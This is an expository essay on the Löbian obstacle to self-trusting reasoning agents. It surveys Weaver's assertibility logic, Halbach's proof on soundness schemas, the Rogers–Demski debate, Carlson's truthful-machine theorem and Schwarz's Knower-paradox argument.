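In the interview with MIRI, Weaver describes the Löbian difficulty as a problem for anyone who reasons within a fixed axiomatic system, but he does not conclude that an agent should reason some other way. He imagines someone objecting that the engineer is badly programmed, and answers with a more liberal rule about which proofs permit an action. The 2013 paper also separates what an agent can prove from what permits it to act, and arrives at the box rule. Its agents still reason in formal systems, S□ and S\*□, so Weaver probably did not think that formal systems were the source of the trouble.

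Weaver comes closer to the diagnosis in an older paper, *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0*, where he first demanded reflective coherence. He argues that a rational actor can go beyond any set of statements we could show the actor would accept, for example by asserting that the set is consistent. If the set consists of the theorems of a formal system, it seems to follow that no such system captures a rational actor.

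Weaver does not draw that conclusion, because he allows exceptions. The actor's language might be unable to express the consistency of the set. A finitist, who does not accept infinite sets, might not recognize the set as legitimate. Some other limitation might keep the actor from seeing that all the statements are valid at once.

Weaver was criticizing the view that predicativists can establish each member of a series that approaches Γ₀ but cannot reach Γ₀ itself. He argues that each step in the series works in essentially the same way, so anyone who understands mathematical induction could accept the whole series, and so reach Γ₀. The logician Georg Kreisel had replied that the general principle behind these steps involves the concept of predicative proof, which has no place in predicative mathematics. Weaver parodies this reply with a predicativist who can infer B from A whenever A implies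 B, but cannot accept modus ponens as a general principle. His later paper *Predicative well-ordering* (2018) repeats the complaint, arguing that to stop exactly at Γ₀, a predicativist would have to make the crucial step in every particular case without ever noticing that they can always make it.

Weaver's work on assertibility makes this complaint less decisive. In 2013 he defended inferring A from a proof of □A in each particular case, but rejected the general law that □A implies A, known as release, because that law leads to a contradiction. So a reasoner can sometimes be right to accept every instance of an inference while refusing to endorse it in general.

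The implicit commitment thesis, discussed by philosophers, is a broader version of Weaver's demand. It holds that anyone who accepts a system is committed to its soundness. In slides on this thesis, Halbach (2026) proves that no consistent system can prove its own soundness schema, using weaker assumptions than Löb's theorem needs. Suppose that S proves its soundness schema, and let γ be a sentence equivalent to "S does not prove γ".

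1. By the soundness schema, S proves "if S proves γ, then γ".
2. By the choice of γ, S also proves "if S proves γ, then not γ".
3. S therefore proves "S does not prove γ". That is equivalent to γ, so S proves γ.
4. By P1, S proves "S proves γ", which contradicts line 3.

The argument uses only one of the three provability conditions, P1. It still works if we replace "S proves" with any predicate that satisfies P1 and the schema, whether or not the predicate describes a formal system.

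### A belief held outside the logic

Morgan Rogers defends the diagnosis in *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The symbols of a logic, L, get their meaning only from what Rogers calls a semantic map, which connects them to the agent's environment. The truth of what L proves depends on this map as well as on L's rules, so L alone cannot guarantee it. For example, a chess program whose rules omit castling can reason without error and still be wrong about which moves its opponent may make.

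Rogers compares this with David Hume's problem of induction, the observation that pure logic gives us no grounds for expecting our inferences about the world to succeed. People reason anyway, because they believe without proof that their reasoning is sound. According to Rogers, an agent can hold the same belief outside L, with less than full certainty, and revise that belief when the agent's conclusions turn out to be wrong. Because the belief covers every proof in L, whoever found it, the agent can leave the search for proofs to a more powerful subordinate and act on the results. Rogers concludes that the Löbian obstacle disappears.

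Rogers accepts Löb's theorem, and warns that adding the belief to L as an axiom would make the system inconsistent. Abram Demski, a co-author of *Understanding Trust*, replied in the comments that this depends on what the belief is:

- **"L is sound."** Adding this to L gives a larger system, L′, which is sound if L is. This is the step from T0 to T1 on the ladder of theories.
- **"L together with this belief is sound."** Adding this leads to a contradiction if L contains ordinary arithmetic.

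An agent with the first belief can trust agents that use L but not agents that share its belief about L, so it cannot trust itself.

Rogers accepted the distinction but replied that the second belief is unnecessary. Both agents can have beliefs that go beyond L, as long as they accept only proofs in L. Demski asked what the extra belief then does. If it helps the first agent decide to build the second, the first agent is using L′ and has built a successor restricted to the weaker L. If the first agent also acts only on proofs in L, it cannot justify building the successor. Demski asked for an agent design that uses the semantic map.

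Rogers answered that any definition of trust under which an agent fails to trust itself must be a bad one. The two did not reach agreement, though Demski later wrote that it had been a mistake to insist on a definition of trust that makes the obstacle unavoidable.

Rogers and Demski were partly discussing different tasks. Rogers's proposal lets an agent act on a finished proof from a subordinate, as in naturalistic trust. But to approve a successor, an agent must rely on proofs that nobody has found yet, by a reasoner that may use all the agent's own beliefs. Demski's objection is correct for that task, and Rogers's post does not describe an agent that can perform it.

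In the button problem, suppose the agent's belief in its own soundness covers its later decisions, including those that depend on the same belief. The agent can then argue that its later self will wait only for a good reason, so it will wait forever. This happens whether the belief is an axiom or something outside the logic. Revising the belief in light of experience does not help, because no observation refutes "somebody will press the button later". With the goal "never destroy the world", an observation could refute the belief, but only after the world had been destroyed.

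### A machine that knows it is truthful

Formal systems are not the source of the trouble, because a machine can know that its own reasoning is sound, provided it does not know which machine it is.

To state the result, logicians add a symbol K to the language of arithmetic, so that KA means "I know A". The machine knows whatever follows from a set of axioms that a program can list. It is truthful if everything it knows is true. It counts as knowing that it is truthful if it knows "if KA, then A" for every A. The logician William Reinhardt conjectured that a truthful machine can know both that it is truthful and that it has *some* code, meaning that some program lists what it knows. Timothy Carlson proved the conjecture in 2000. *Fast-collapsing theories* (Alexander, 2013) describes his proof as using sophisticated results about the structure of the infinite numbers.

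The statements "if KA, then A" resemble the soundness schema but are harmless here because K attaches directly to a sentence, as "not" does, and does not apply to code numbers. The diagonal lemma therefore cannot produce a sentence that means "I do not know this sentence".

Suppose the machine also knows its code, e. It can then replace "I know A" with the arithmetical statement "program e lists the code number of A". The diagonal lemma applies to that statement, and the machine has the soundness schema for its own system. Its knowledge is therefore inconsistent, by the four-line proof above. So a truthful machine cannot know both its code and its truthfulness.

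However, a machine can know its own code if it does not also know that it is truthful. Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, constructs such a machine, and it is in fact truthful. The construction relies on Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets a program use its own code. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents likewise know which system they reason in but cannot prove it sound.

Carlson's theorem also limits what follows from Weaver's 2005 argument. A rational actor might be a machine that knows that everything it accepts is true but does not know which program lists what it accepts. If we showed the machine its code, it could infer that the system with that code is consistent, and so go beyond that system, as Weaver says a rational actor should. But another program could list the machine's enlarged knowledge, and the machine would not know that program's code.

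The button problem gives a concrete example of what such a machine cannot know about itself. Suppose a truthful machine faces the button at every step and presses at step n unless it knows that it will press later. Suppose it also knows that it is truthful and that it follows this rule. By the usual argument for postponing, it then knows at every step that it will press later, so it never presses. What it knew is therefore false, which contradicts the assumption that it is truthful.

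A truthful machine that trusts itself and follows this rule therefore cannot know that it follows the rule. Not knowing this keeps it consistent, but an agent that does not know how its later self will decide can hardly plan around those decisions.

Nor does Carlson's theorem make it easier to build successors, because an agent that writes its successor's program knows the successor's code. If the successor is an exact copy, the agent must not realize this, or it would learn its own code. Alexander (2020), in *Self-referential theories*, studies whole families of theories that refer to one another, with an ordering that determines which ones each theory vouches for. If the ordering is well-founded, either of these arrangements is possible:

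- Each theory states the codes of all the theories, including its own, and the truth of every theory below it.
- Each theory states its own truth as well, but states exact codes only for the theories below it. It also states that every theory has some code.

Both arrangements fail for every ordering that is not well-founded if the theories must include some basic facts about computable ordinals, infinite numbers that a program can describe. Without that requirement, both are possible for some orderings that are not well-founded, although the proof does not produce an example. The endless chain that designers of tiling agents want cannot be one of these exceptions. In that chain, theory 0 would include statements of theory 1's code and truth, theory 1 would include the same for theory 2, and so on. The procrastination theorem shows that such theories cannot all be true.

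### Minds that are not machines

Carlson's result shows that a machine can escape part of the difficulty, and Schwarz (2025) argues in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox* that a mind would still face the difficulty even if it were not a machine. Both points are part of the case against blaming the trouble on equating an agent with a formal system.

Schwarz is replying to J. R. Lucas, who argued in 1961 that the human mind can do more than any machine, because we can see that the Gödel sentence of any system proposed as a model of our reasoning is true. According to Schwarz, this assumes that we can reason coherently about our own mathematical knowledge. The Knower paradox, which uses a sentence G equivalent to "the mathematician does not know G", gives a reason to doubt that assumption.

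Let G be the sentence "The mathematician does not know G". If the mathematician knew G, then G would be true, and the mathematician would not know it. So the mathematician does not know G, which means G is true. But the mathematician can follow this proof from premises that seem to be known, and should therefore know G. This is Halbach's four-line proof with "knows" in place of "proves", and it does not assume that a program could list what the mathematician knows.

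Knowledge implies truth, so one might blame the paradox on the same thing that causes the liar paradox. Schwarz therefore gives a second argument about beliefs, which can be false. If a program can list a mind's beliefs, and they are consistent with PA, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA and the beliefs together cannot prove the formal statement that the beliefs are consistent with PA.

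If no program can list the beliefs, the usual proof of P3 no longer works. Schwarz instead assumes positive introspection, which means that whenever the mind believes A, it also believes that it believes A.

1. Suppose that PA derives A from the beliefs A₁, ..., Aₙ.
2. By positive introspection, the mind believes that it believes each of these.
3. PA can verify the derivation of A from A₁, ..., Aₙ.
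4. So "A follows from my beliefs" itself follows from the mind's beliefs, as P3 requires.

Schwarz concludes that even a mind that is not a machine cannot consistently believe that its beliefs are consistent, as long as it is aware of what it believes.

A commenter found a gap in this argument in April 2026, and Schwarz conceded it. The thought "my mathematical beliefs are consistent" is not a mathematical sentence. Someone whose only mathematical belief is 0 = 0 could have this thought without believing the long formal sentence that expresses it in arithmetic. Schwarz still suspects there is a real paradox, and finds it odd that the formal sentence cannot even follow from the mind's beliefs.

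The gap makes no difference to an agent whose beliefs are formal sentences, but Gödel's theorem already covered that agent. It does matter for human minds, the case Schwarz's argument was meant to add, so the belief argument does not yet prove that people face the same limit. The Knower paradox is stronger evidence, because it needs only that knowledge implies truth and that one can come to know something by following a proof. Löb's argument likewise applies to Weaver's □, even though Weaver (2025) treats assertibility as open-ended.

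### A deliberately simple model

The work on tiling agents may not require real agents to resemble formal systems. In a discussion of the tiling paper on LessWrong, a critic asked why its model should resemble any AI that people might build. Yudkowsky replied that the paper was a first attempt at the conceptual problem of describing a decision rule that stably reproduces itself. He said that he and Herreshoff had invented a simple formalism to work on one sharply defined difficulty. They did not mean that Gödel's theorems would block AI, that the formalism would suit a real AI, or that a realistic agent would be the same design scaled up, with probabilities and limited computing power added.

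On this view, a critic who objects that an agent is more than a formal system would have to show that the difficulty disappears in a better model. Reflective oracles and the probabilistic logic of Christiano and colleagues both replace proof with something else, but in both an agent can still fail to press the button. Weaver told MIRI that such research is "very theoretical" and compared it to pure mathematics, most of which never finds a use, though some becomes very important and it is hard to predict which.

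Another objection in these discussions was that natural and cultural evolution produced reasoners who need no formalized deductive system, so ordinary AI development might do the same. This is a good reason to doubt that the Löbian obstacle will prevent anyone from building capable agents. But evolution produced those reasoners without any advance proof that they would reason well, and a designer who wants to know beforehand that an agent's trust in its successors is warranted still has to explain why it is.
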